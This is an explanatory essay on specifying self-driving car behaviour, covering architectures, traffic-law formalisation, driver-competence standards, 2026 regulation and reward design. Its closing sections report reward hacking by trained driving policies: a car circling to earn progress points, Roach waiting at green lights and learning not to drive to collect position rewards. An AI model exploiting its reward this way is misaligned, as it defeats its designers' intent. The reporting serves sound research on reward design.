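# Specifying what a self-driving car should do, and why the whole system is harder to bound than its parts

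## What a self-driving system is and what it means to specify one

A self-driving car can drive itself, at least in some places and at some times, without a person watching the road. Engineers and regulators call the equipment that does this an automated driving system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis within stated operating conditions. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. Some parts of the task, such as small steering corrections within a lane, happen over milliseconds, while others, such as deciding whether to overtake, happen over seconds.

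Specifying a self-driving system means writing down what it must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether it does. Engineers have long done this for brakes and headlamps, but they have no complete text to work from when specifying driving as a whole. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) identifies two main open problems in the field, the lack of machine-readable statements of acceptable driving and the question of how to specify what other road users will do.

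### From sensors to steering

A single street scene can show how a self-driving system works and where specifying it becomes difficult. A self-driving car is on a two-way street with a solid centre line, and a van is double-parked ahead in its lane. A cyclist riding between the car and the van will soon have to move out around the van, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of parts, each working on the output of the one before. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation step combines the data with a map to locate the car. Perception uses the data to identify objects, such as a stationary van, a slow cyclist or an oncoming car, and to estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will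 be over the next several seconds, including whether the cyclist is about to swing out. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The chain lets engineers test, repair or replace one part at a time, but it also passes mistakes from one part to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Similarly, if perception labels the van as a vehicle waiting in a queue, the planner will respond correctly to that label and wait behind it, even though there is no queue. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the connections between parts are fragile even when nothing has gone wrong. Engineers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with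 good planning, and prediction may produce forecasts in a form the planner can't use.

An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path or a set of steering and speed commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve that output. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Developers commonly train such a network first to copy good human drivers and then to earn rewards for behavior such as keeping wider safety margins and changing speed more smoothly.

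The two designs now overlap, however. According to Guan and colleagues, many systems described as end-to-end still produce maps of occupied space or lists of objects. They count as end-to-end because every part is trained to improve the final driving plan. Waymo, the robotaxi company, places its own system between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components train together but which also outputs explicit objects and road elements, so that other software can check them. A separate onboard layer then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance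 on single end-to-end systems introduces risk. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells a rival design.

A self-driving system's design affects what anyone can specify. A requirement such as "detect every cyclist within 50 metres" needs an output that lists cyclists. If a network has no such output, requirements can apply only to how the car drives. Much of the safety literature assumes that the system has separate parts. For example, *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explicitly limits its proposals to machine learning for specific tasks and sets aside end-to-end uses because they raise too many open questions.

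### The terms

Operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and times in which the system is allowed to drive. A robotaxi company might let its cars drive only on mapped streets in one city, only below 70 km/h, and never in snow. Standards call these conditions the "operational design domain".

An objective is what the system is built or trained to achieve, often expressed as a score to maximise. A simple score would add points for distance covered and subtract points for hard braking. A constraint is a condition that a plan has to meet whatever its score. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British company Five AI used both. The company's hard constraints ruled out collisions, leaving the road, and any motion the vehicle physically could not perform. It also had "soft constraints", such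 as steady progress and low jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), which were in effect part of the objective because the planner could trade them against each other.

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough to check a system against it, and may combine objectives, constraints and operating conditions. For example, it might include the rule "If a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car stops before the stop line." Many official requirements are much less precise. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. According to the UN News report *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they call for performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. This requirement on the whole car is sensible, but before testers can apply it, someone must decide which human driver to compare the car with,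 in which situations, and how to measure performance.

A bound is a justified upper limit on how often or how badly something goes wrong, under stated assumptions. The distance a car needs to stop is a good first example. If the car travels at speed v, starts braking after a delay t and then slows at a rate of at least b, it stops within

vt + v²/(2b).

At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and braking of at least 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is at most about 10 metres. On ice, where braking might reach only 2 metres per second squared, the same formula gives more than 21 metres. The 10-metre bound is valid only on roads with enough grip for the assumed braking.

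### Why "drive safely to the destination" does not settle the matter

Suppose the van leaves 2.2 metres between its side and the centre line, and the self-driving car is 1.9 metres wide. The car can wait behind the van. It can cross the line, by 0.7 metres to leave a metre beside the van, or by much more to overtake the cyclist at the same time. Or it can let the cyclist through and then pass the van without touching the line, with 15 centimetres to spare on each side.

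An instruction to drive safely to the destination does not determine which of these the car should do. If "safely" means the lowest chance of a collision in the next few seconds, the car should wait. But a planner that reapplies this reading every second will wait as long as the van stays, and the passenger may never arrive. If "safely" means no more dangerously than a competent person would drive, all three are acceptable, since competent people do all three on different days. Many of them would let the oncoming car go by, hang back behind the cyclist and then cross the line. The person reading the instruction has to supply that plan, using what they already know about roughly how much delay is worth how much risk. An objective is underspecified when it leaves open which of several very different behaviours is wanted.

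The natural response is to add rules. "Never cross a solid line" stops the car from crossing the line to get around the parked vehicle (the next section discusses whether traffic law is that strict). "Keep a metre away from parked vehicles" stops it from squeezing past. The car can then only wait, until somebody reasonably adds "do not block traffic". Few people would object to any of these three rules, but together they forbid every option that the original specification allowed.

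Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, found the same difficulty in specifying a cleaning robot. An employer who wants a robot to replace a cleaner could specify its actions (where and how to sweep), the things it should remove (which kinds of dirt), or the result (how the floor should look). For the van, these would correspond to the manoeuvre, the clearances to keep, and arrival without harm. Each approach would lead to a different specification and quite possibly a different car.

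### Three gaps

What people want from the car and what it does on the street can come apart in three places.

The first gap is between what people want and what they write down. Safety engineers call this the semantic gap. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the difference between a system's implicit, ambiguous intended functions and its explicit specification. The paper traces the gap to three causes: surroundings too varied and changeable to describe completely, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. When a human was driving, nobody had to write down how long to wait behind a van, because the driver would use some judgement. Without a driver, the specification has to cover such decisions, even for situations in which no completely safe action is available. Harel and colleagues ask whether a valet-parking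 robot would notice a child left in the car, or a pet asleep underneath it. Any customer would want it to, but a specification could easily mention neither.

The second gap lies between what is written and what is built. It includes ordinary faults, such as a software bug or a dead sensor, but learned components can also fail without any part breaking. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a person, the same network gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. They also argue that using machine learning to close the first gap, by having a network learn from examples what nobody managed to put into rules, turns the work of writing the specification into the work of showing that the learned behaviour matches the intention. This seems right, and it matters more as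 end-to-end models spread.

The third gap is between the conditions the designers assumed and those the car meets. For example, the car may meet ice when its stopping distance assumes good grip. Other people are a harder case. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that nobody can specify proper behaviour in city traffic without assuming what other drivers might do, and that whenever a driver violates the assumption, the overall system may no longer be safe. If the planner pulls out around the van on the assumption that the oncoming car will hold its speed, and that car accelerates, then perception, planner and brakes may all have worked as specified. In *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a page of guidance on assuring autonomous systems, the University of York asks developers to show that the car drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then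 reaches a safe state. A car can feasibly detect heavy rain, but it is much less clear how it would detect that the drivers around it have stopped behaving as its designers expected.

The same symptom can come from any of the three. Suppose the car sits behind the van for twenty minutes. The specification may not have set a limit on waiting. Or it may have required the car to go around after a minute, but the perception system misclassified the van as queueing traffic. Or the designers may have assumed that vans on this street leave quickly, which isn't true today because it is market day. A new rule about waiting times would fix the first case and do little for the second. In the third, it might send the car into a street full of pedestrians that nobody had planned for.

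### Two claims about the whole

People often say that a self-driving system is harder to pin down as a whole than in its parts. Here, a part is a component with its own inputs and outputs, such as perception or the planner. The whole system is all the parts working together in traffic, along with the other people on the road and the remote staff who support the cars. The statement combines two claims, and an argument for one may not support the other.

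Some people argue that a whole self-driving system is harder to specify than its parts. A requirement for the brakes can be written in one line, but the requirement for how to behave behind the van ran into difficulty after three rules. Serious opponents of this view argue that the whole system is easier to specify, because people can define a crash more easily than they can define good enough perception.

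The other claim is that the whole system is harder to bound than its parts, even when the requirement is clear. "Fewer than one fatal crash in 500 million kilometres" is easy to write, but it is hard to justify the belief that a particular fleet meets it. The stopping-distance formula needed only a speed, a delay and a braking rate, while meeting a limit on fatal crashes depends on every part, how the parts affect one another, and what other road users do. Burton and McDermid call failures that arise from such interactions "systemic failure", and checking each component separately can miss them.

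A system can also be easy to bound but hard to specify. A car that never moves faster than walking pace has a low and easily justified limit on how hard it can hit anything, but that limit doesn't help decide whether it should have gone around the van. Burton and McDermid draw nearly the same distinction when they separate specification uncertainty, doubt about what acceptable behaviour is, from assurance uncertainty, doubt about whether the argument and evidence for safety hold up. They add that the first can contribute to the second. If a company proves a limit on collisions per kilometre, but the public also cares about ambulances stuck behind stationary cars, the proof may be sound and still cover only some of what people wanted.

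## Choosing a standard of good driving

A specification for a self-driving car has to start from a standard of good driving. The car could obey traffic law, drive as a careful and competent human would, or drive in a way that satisfies the people it affects. On an empty road with clear signs, all three standards lead to the same behaviour. They can differ when the car is behind a double-parked van, with a cyclist ahead and another car oncoming. The law may let the self-driving car cross the centre line at once, a competent driver might let the oncoming car go by first, and the cyclist may want the self-driving car to stay back until it and the bicycle are both past the van.

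### Obeying traffic law

Traffic law is the obvious place to begin. Legislators have already written it, it applies to everyone on the road, and drivers expect one another to follow it. It specifies which side of the road to drive on, how fast cars may go and who must stop at a red light. Some governments have extended it to self-driving cars. Nevada, for example, requires them to comply with its rules of the road.

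The law is less rigid than the rule "never cross a solid line", which helped to keep the car stuck behind the van. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, lets a driver cross a solid centre line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. This exception could let the car pass the van, but its developers would have to decide whether passing is "necessary" when the van's driver may be back in thirty seconds, and how far away an oncoming car must be for the road to be "clear".

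Vague terms appear throughout traffic law. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, find considerable ambiguity in the "reasonable care" that drivers owe to others, and add that its interpretation must follow social norms, which change. In Nevada, a driver entering a highway must yield until able to proceed with "reasonable safety", so a developer has to define safety separately before applying the rule. British law makes it an offence to drive without due care and attention. The courts test for this by asking whether the driving fell below what they would expect of a competent and careful driver, so the legal standard here is the competent-driver standard.

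Some rules also depend on what other people do. Abeywickrama and colleagues quote the Highway Code's instruction not to "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". Suppose the self-driving car pulls out around the van while an oncoming car is 80 metres away. It has kept the rule if the other driver holds her speed, but broken it if she gets nervous and slows down.

Read literally, the instruction would also forbid much ordinary driving, since joining a busy motorway nearly always makes another driver slow down. United Nations negotiators met the same difficulty when they drafted guidance on a ban on "unreasonable disruption" to traffic. In April 2026 the UK proposed wording to make clear that a self-driving car may use on-ramps, slow for traffic lights and wait at unprotected turns, even though other road users then have to adjust their speed. GlobalAutoRegs, a website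 that tracks vehicle rulemaking, includes the proposal in its entry *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

Rules can also conflict. Outside business and residential districts, Nevada drivers must signal continuously for at least the last 300 feet before a turn. They also may not travel more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. If moving into that lane counts as a separate manoeuvre with its own signal, a driver can't obey both rules. Human drivers hardly notice, because they signal when it seems sensible and nobody measures the distance. A self-driving car's developers have to decide which rule the car should break, usually by ranking the rules in order of priority, with little guidance from the law.

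Good drivers also break rules. Someone who briefly crosses a solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more room may be driving both illegally and well. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles acknowledges that people sometimes need to break certain rules, and that a machine may struggle to judge when. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allows some leeway by counting a car as travelling "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Yet the same Act lets ministers suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation over a single infraction. The two provisions are compatible, since ministers may choose not to act, but a developer can't tell from the text which infractions they would forgive.

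### Writing a traffic rule in logic

If loose wording is the trouble, one remedy is to rewrite the rules in a language that has no loose words. Researchers often use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what holds over time. Sogokon and colleagues describe its usual operators, which include □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Early versions treat time as a series of steps. Later ones attach real durations, so that ◇[0,T] means "at some point within T seconds". An instruction to reach the destination within T seconds and stay safe throughout becomes

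◇[0,T] Target ∧ □[0,T] Safe.

The work then lies in defining "Safe". In 2017 Rizaldi and colleagues, whose work Sogokon and colleagues review, formalised German rules on overtaking. One of them requires that when a driver moves into the left lane, "no following road user shall be endangered". A simple translation would be

□ (changing_left → gap ≥ d_safe).

In words, whenever the car is changing to the left lane, the gap to the next vehicle behind it in that lane is at least d_safe. A computer can check this against any recorded drive. But the German rule specifies no such distance, so Rizaldi and colleagues had to define "endangered" precisely, a step they called "concretisation".

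A worked example shows how much depends on that step. The car moves out at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and a driver is coming up behind in the left lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. One translator might call that driver endangered if he could not stop in time should the overtaking car brake hard. If both vehicles brake at 6 metres per second squared, then

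d_safe = 30 × 1.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 25²/(2 × 6) ≈ 68 metres.

Another translator might assume that the overtaking car keeps its speed, and call the driver behind endangered only if he must brake harder than a gentle 3 metres per second squared. He closes the gap at 5 metres per second while he reacts, then needs a little more room to match speeds:

d_safe = 5 × 1.5 + 5²/(2 × 3) ≈ 12 metres.

Both translations are precise, and the wording of the rule allows both. A judge might well find 12 metres absurd at that speed, but would be relying on something other than the text. The translator also has to decide when a lane change begins (with the indicator, or with the first wheel over the line?) and what to assume if the driver behind speeds up. Translating the rule into logic doesn't remove these judgements, but it does turn them into numbers that other people can see and dispute.

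Motional, a robotaxi developer, and Kontrol, which makes software for checking driving against traffic law, separately translated the same two Nevada rules into mathematical form, one on yielding at intersections and one on turn signals. They used much the same mathematics for space and time but wrote different rules. Motional tried to capture the intention behind each rule, which made its versions broader and stricter. Kontrol kept to the text and assumed that other rules covered whatever was missing. For example, the turn-signal rule sets a minimum signalling distance but no maximum, so Kontrol set no maximum, while Motional added one from other sources.

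The yielding rule does not define yielding. A strict translation could require the yielding car to stay out of the whole intersection until the other vehicle has left it, while a lenient one could require it to stay out of only the area where the two paths cross. Finding that area may require predicting where the other vehicle will go, and many companies use proprietary prediction methods. Software in two cars could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same manoeuvre was legal. The experiment was small, with two teams and two rules, but the teams also diverged on the turn-signal rule, which they had picked because it looked clear-cut.

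A signalling rule is easier to check after a drive than during it. In business and residential districts, the minimum is 100 feet of signalling before a turn, which can be measured from a recording of the whole drive. On the road, the car has to plan the turn at least 100 feet ahead, and if its route changes too late for that, the violation can be identified only afterwards. The car also has to identify which kind of district it is in, so its map must record district types.

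In 2019, Five AI proposed a "digital highway code" for the whole of Britain. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, had said that such a code might be desirable but would be "extremely difficult to produce". Singapore has gone part of the way towards one with its technical reference for self-driving vehicles, which states some traffic rules more formally and identifies others that don't apply to a machine, such as checking the rear-view mirror before changing lanes.

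### Driving as a careful and competent human would

Comparing the car with a good driver covers situations that nobody thought to list and lets the car act sensibly where a rule fits badly. It also excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, who would count in a comparison with the average driver. The UK government makes this point in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars. Lawyers already know the phrase "careful and competent", which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as the legal benchmark for judging human drivers.

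When the government asked for evidence in 2025, no clear definition of a careful and competent driver emerged. According to *Automated vehicles*, respondents listed behaviours such as smooth control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. Asked what a driver *better* than careful and competent would do, they named many of the same things. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver proficient enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for self-driving vehicles.

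Manufacturers may end up choosing the standard themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal from May 2026 for UN guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard. A manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or with a set of behaviours. This is practical, but two companies could satisfy the same requirement using different reference drivers.

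The British draft bases its standard on behaviour, and the government declines for now to set a numerical target. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is weaker for machines than for people. A driving examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat will also stop for one carrying a ladder, but can't assume the same of a network like the one that switched from pedestrian to road sign between two video frames. A behavioural test is therefore good evidence of how a car normally drives but poor evidence of its rare failures. RoSPA, the British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons, such as those of crash totals, can also mask important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

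The British standard is also somewhat circular. The draft's first principle is that self-driving cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, but the law on careless driving refers back to the competent and careful driver. A developer with a hard case may therefore find no help in either. Sogokon and colleagues similarly think that present methods cannot formalise aviation rules that refer to a pilot of a certain skill.

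### Satisfying the people affected

A car can obey the law and drive much as a competent person would, and still frighten the cyclist beside it. The remaining standard is whether the people affected accept how the car drives. This gives a say to those who bear the risk, but they want different things. At the van, the passenger wants to keep moving, the cyclist wants room, and the drivers behind want the lane cleared.

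Britain's two Law Commissions asked whether self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but their opinions otherwise differed. *Automated vehicles* reports that in a later government consultation 56% of respondents favoured the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. Researchers then held six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard but often found "competent and careful" ambiguous. They accepted it more readily once it was clear that it meant better than average.

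These results are about a phrase, so a car's planner can't use them to determine how long to wait behind a van. Public acceptance seems more useful for checking a specification than for writing one, because people can often tell that a draft neglects them even if they could not have written it. The UK Parliament gave it roughly this role. Ministers must consult bodies that represent industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and both Houses must approve the resulting statement. The draft also includes an instruction for developers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that saved many car occupants but injured more cyclists could fail that test even if total casualties fell.

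### One definition for every car

Governments could go further and write a single comprehensive definition of how every self-driving car should behave. This would help developers, who can't build to unstated expectations and need to know how the car should behave before they can work out what its maps and perception require. Other road users would find the cars easier to predict. A shared definition might also prevent disputes like the one in 2021 between San Francisco and the robotaxi company Cruise over where its cars could legally stop to pick up passengers. There is also a democratic argument, since what counts as acceptable driving on public roads is a public matter that each company now largely decides alone.

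The main objection to defining good driving is that definitions become rigid. Drivers bend rules in unusual circumstances, but a car held to a fixed margin will keep it even when there is a good reason not to. Predictability can also cause problems, because pedestrians who learn that a car always yields may step out in front of it more and more often, until it barely moves.

A written definition would also either change who has priority on the street or make the current priorities harder to change. In the 1920s American motoring groups promoted the term "jaywalking", and many states then wrote it into law. Today's rules often give pedestrians more priority than drivers do in practice, so cars that followed the rules literally would shift priority towards pedestrians, while a definition based on how people actually drive would entrench the priority of cars. Industry would have an advantage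 in drafting the definition, because outsiders can't easily challenge its claims about what is feasible. Cars also differ in ability, so a gap that is safe for one may be too small for another with weaker sensors.

Most of these objections apply to a text that is complete and fixed. They are weaker against a narrower public definition that legislators can revise. The case for a common rule is strongest where a misunderstanding causes a crash, as with yielding. How long to wait behind a van could reasonably differ between cities. Someone still has to decide which level of government writes the definition. In the United States, national authorities regulate vehicles while states and localities regulate driving, but a self-driving car's driving is part of the vehicle.

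### What regulators required in December 2026

The part of Britain's Act on authorising self-driving cars was still not in force in June 2026, and ministers may not authorise any vehicle until a Statement of Safety Principles takes effect. The government published a draft of the statement that month. Consultation ran until 9 September, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The Act permits a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, but the draft sets a standard equivalent to that driver's. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay deployment.

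The UN rules that UN News reported in June come in two forms. One is a UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified those countries that the regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement. This regulation binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

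Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road and a safety case than on pass/fail tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum this in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft technical regulation's requirement that the system "shall not cause a collision". Because this covers only collisions the system causes, a car that another driver hits from behind may have complied.

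The United States belongs to the second agreement. In January 2026, NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, issued a *Notice and Request for Comment* on the draft technical regulation, asking among other things whether it conflicts with existing federal vehicle standards. The notice imposes no requirements.

Since 2022, the European Commission has required manufacturers to show that their self-driving systems are free of "unreasonable risk". EU law capped registrations of self-driving vehicles at 1,500 a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for lifting that cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

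| Official text | Operative words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" | Enacted; no authorisations until the safety principles take effect |
| UK Statement of Safety Principles | "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers" | Draft |
| UN Regulation on automated driving systems | "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" | Not in force |
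| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | risk not "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations | In force |
| EU Regulation 2026/481, for automated valet parking | "shall avoid all collisions" in the direction of driving | In force |
| US federal notice on the UN technical regulation | No required behaviour of its own | Request for comment only |

The EU's general rule compares the car with a "manually driven vehicle" and does not mention a careful driver. On its face, this is a lower standard than the British or UN wording, although much depends on whose driving counts as "comparable".

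The valet-parking rule is far stricter. In a parking area, at no more than 30 km/h, a car can nearly always stop in time, so the Commission could demand that it avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. But the manufacturer still sets part of the requirement. It chooses the safety distance and specifies the "smallest relevant object" for the tests, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". If a system can't detect a crawling child, the standard tests may use something larger, even though the ban on collisions still covers the child. The approval authority can order additional tests, but they will include a crawling child only if someone there thinks of it.

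## Writing the objective as a single score

A planner can't compute with a phrase such as "careful and competent". To program a planner to choose between two paths, or to train a network to choose, engineers usually need to score each drive, with higher scores for better drives. They therefore have to settle questions the official standards leave open, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

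### From a drive to a number

A reward function gives a number to each small step of a drive, often a tenth of a second long. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the score of a whole drive as a sum,

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where each R depends on the situation before the step, what the car did, and the situation afterwards. Engineers who design planners often work with a cost instead, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Since traffic involves chance, the same software can score well on one drive and badly on the next, so the objective is the average score over many drives. In reinforcement learning, the software drives in a simulator and a training procedure keeps adjusting it towards whatever raises that average.

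The reward is usually a weighted sum. Designers list everything that matters, decide how to measure each item, and give each a weight. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car.

The weights in the score matter as much as the list of things it counts. Suppose the car behind the double-parked van must wait 300 seconds if it stays put until the van leaves. Crossing the centre line takes 10 seconds and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Squeezing through without touching the line takes 20 seconds and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a scrape. A designer sets a penalty of 1 point per second of delay, plus a fixed penalty for crossing the line and another for any collision, including a scrape.

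| Points charged | Wait | Cross the line | Squeeze through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 20, collision 100,000 | −300 | **−30.1** | −120 |
| Line 500, collision 100,000 | −300 | −510.1 | **−120** |
| Line 500, collision 1,000,000 | **−300** | −511 | −1,020 |

Every row lists the same items, but a different manoeuvre wins in each. No single weight looks absurd, and a designer who picked the weights one at a time might not notice which manoeuvre they had chosen. A weighted sum also lets enough of one item outweigh another, so a long enough delay will always justify crossing the line. The next section covers ranked rules, which are a way to prevent such trade-offs.

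Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit, which would at least make the weights easier to discuss. But they found no research on how to measure whether a score matches the interests of the people it affects. Designers tend to train a car on a candidate score and judge its driving by eye.

### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks that designers can apply to a score before or during training. They tried the checks on 19 papers about reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 of them closely. The survey is now old, but the mistakes it found are still easy to make.

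The first check is for reward shaping, which means giving points for behaviour the designer expects to help, as well as for the results they want. Shaping is tempting because the results that matter most, such as arriving, come late in a drive, and a learner that gets no points until then has little to learn from. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. They gave points for staying near the lane centre, for passing other vehicles, or for steering straight at all times, and some took points away for changing lanes. Each of these rules sometimes encourages bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

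Real goals can conflict too. A penalty for using fuel, for example, discourages accelerating out of danger. But if the designer has weighted fuel and collisions correctly, trading some of one for the other to raise the score makes the drive better overall. With a hint such as points for lane-keeping, the car can collect the points while the drive gets worse. Some mathematical methods guarantee that adding hints won't change which driving policy is best, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

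Another check compares the score with judgements that nearly everyone shares. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Nine of the 10 papers they studied closely gave enough detail to score both, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

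A loophole is a way to earn points while defeating their purpose. In the standard example, a car that is rewarded for progress learns to earn points indefinitely by driving in circles. To test for a loophole, a designer can take a drive that shows odd behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and score both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably at fault, and more training won't fix it.

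The remaining four checks can suggest a flaw but don't prove one. First, the score may leave something out, so that thing carries no weight. A score that gives points for progress but none for comfort will tend to produce a car that lurches. Second, the score may count something twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover the same dented bumper. Third, the designers may have tuned the score by trial and error until the trained car looked right, as had all eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues. The weights may then suit only one learning algorithm in one simulator, and nobody knows what effect they will have elsewhere. Fourth, the published description may be incomplete. Only one of the 10 closely studied papers fully stated its reward, when a drive ends, how long a step lasts, and how much less a later reward counts than an earlier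 one.

### How many kilometres per crash

To find how much risk a score tolerates, Knox and colleagues ask how often a car could crash before its average score fell to that of a car that stays parked. Take a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a trip of 10 km and a penalty of 100 points for a crash, which always happens halfway. Then

- staying parked scores 0,
- a completed trip scores 10,
- a trip with a crash scores 5 − 100 = −95.

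It takes 9.5 completed trips to make up for one crash. Those trips cover 95 km and the failed one adds 5 km, so driving and staying parked score the same at one crash per 100 km. A car that crashes less often scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

The trip length and the place of the crash drop out of the result. At break-even, the points earned over all the kilometres driven equal the penalty for one crash, so

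tolerated distance per crash = crash penalty ÷ reward per kilometre.

The formula assumes that staying parked scores zero. If refusing a trip scores −10 points, because it leaves a passenger at the kerb, the threshold in the example falls to 47.5 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would count as acceptable.

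A designer can also use the formula to calculate the penalty from a chosen crash rate. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so with a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a car would break even at that rate if the crash penalty were about 829,000 points. But that figure covers both dented bumpers and deaths, which would need separate penalties in a real score.

### Larger training runs

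Since that survey, researchers have trained driving software on far more simulated experience, and some have designed their rewards with the older failures in mind. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) started from Roach, a popular earlier system whose reward combined terms for speed, position and orientation. Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights because it earned points for correctly standing still at red ones. Lights in the simulator were mostly red, so it could ignore the short green phase and keep earning points.

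CaRL's reward has one main ingredient, the percentage of the route completed. At each step,

reward = (percentage of route covered in this step) × (penalty factors) − T.

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1. Driving on the wrong side of the road makes the factor 0, so the car earns nothing for that stretch. Speeding reduces the factor gradually, to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit, and coming within a second of a predicted collision halves it. A serious failure, such as a collision, running a red light or standing still for more than 90 seconds, ends the drive. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and running red lights. A whole route is worth 100 points however long the car takes, so the car cannot keep collecting points indefinitely.

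Under this reward, the car at the van should fairly clearly cross into the opposite lane when it can do so without a crash. On a 1 km route, driving 20 metres in that lane lowers the score by 2 points, while waiting too long ends the drive and loses all the points the car could have earned on the rest of the route.

CaRL's simpler reward was harder to learn from when each update of the network used 256 samples of driving. It produced a driving score of 21 out of 100 in the CARLA simulator, while Roach's reward produced 34. With 1,024 samples per update, CaRL's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because the car trained on Roach's reward had learned not to drive on many routes, which earned it high rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL on 300 million samples, which took a week on one eight-GPU machine, and it scored 64. A rule-based planner scored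 73, with the help of advance information about the test scenarios that no real car would have.

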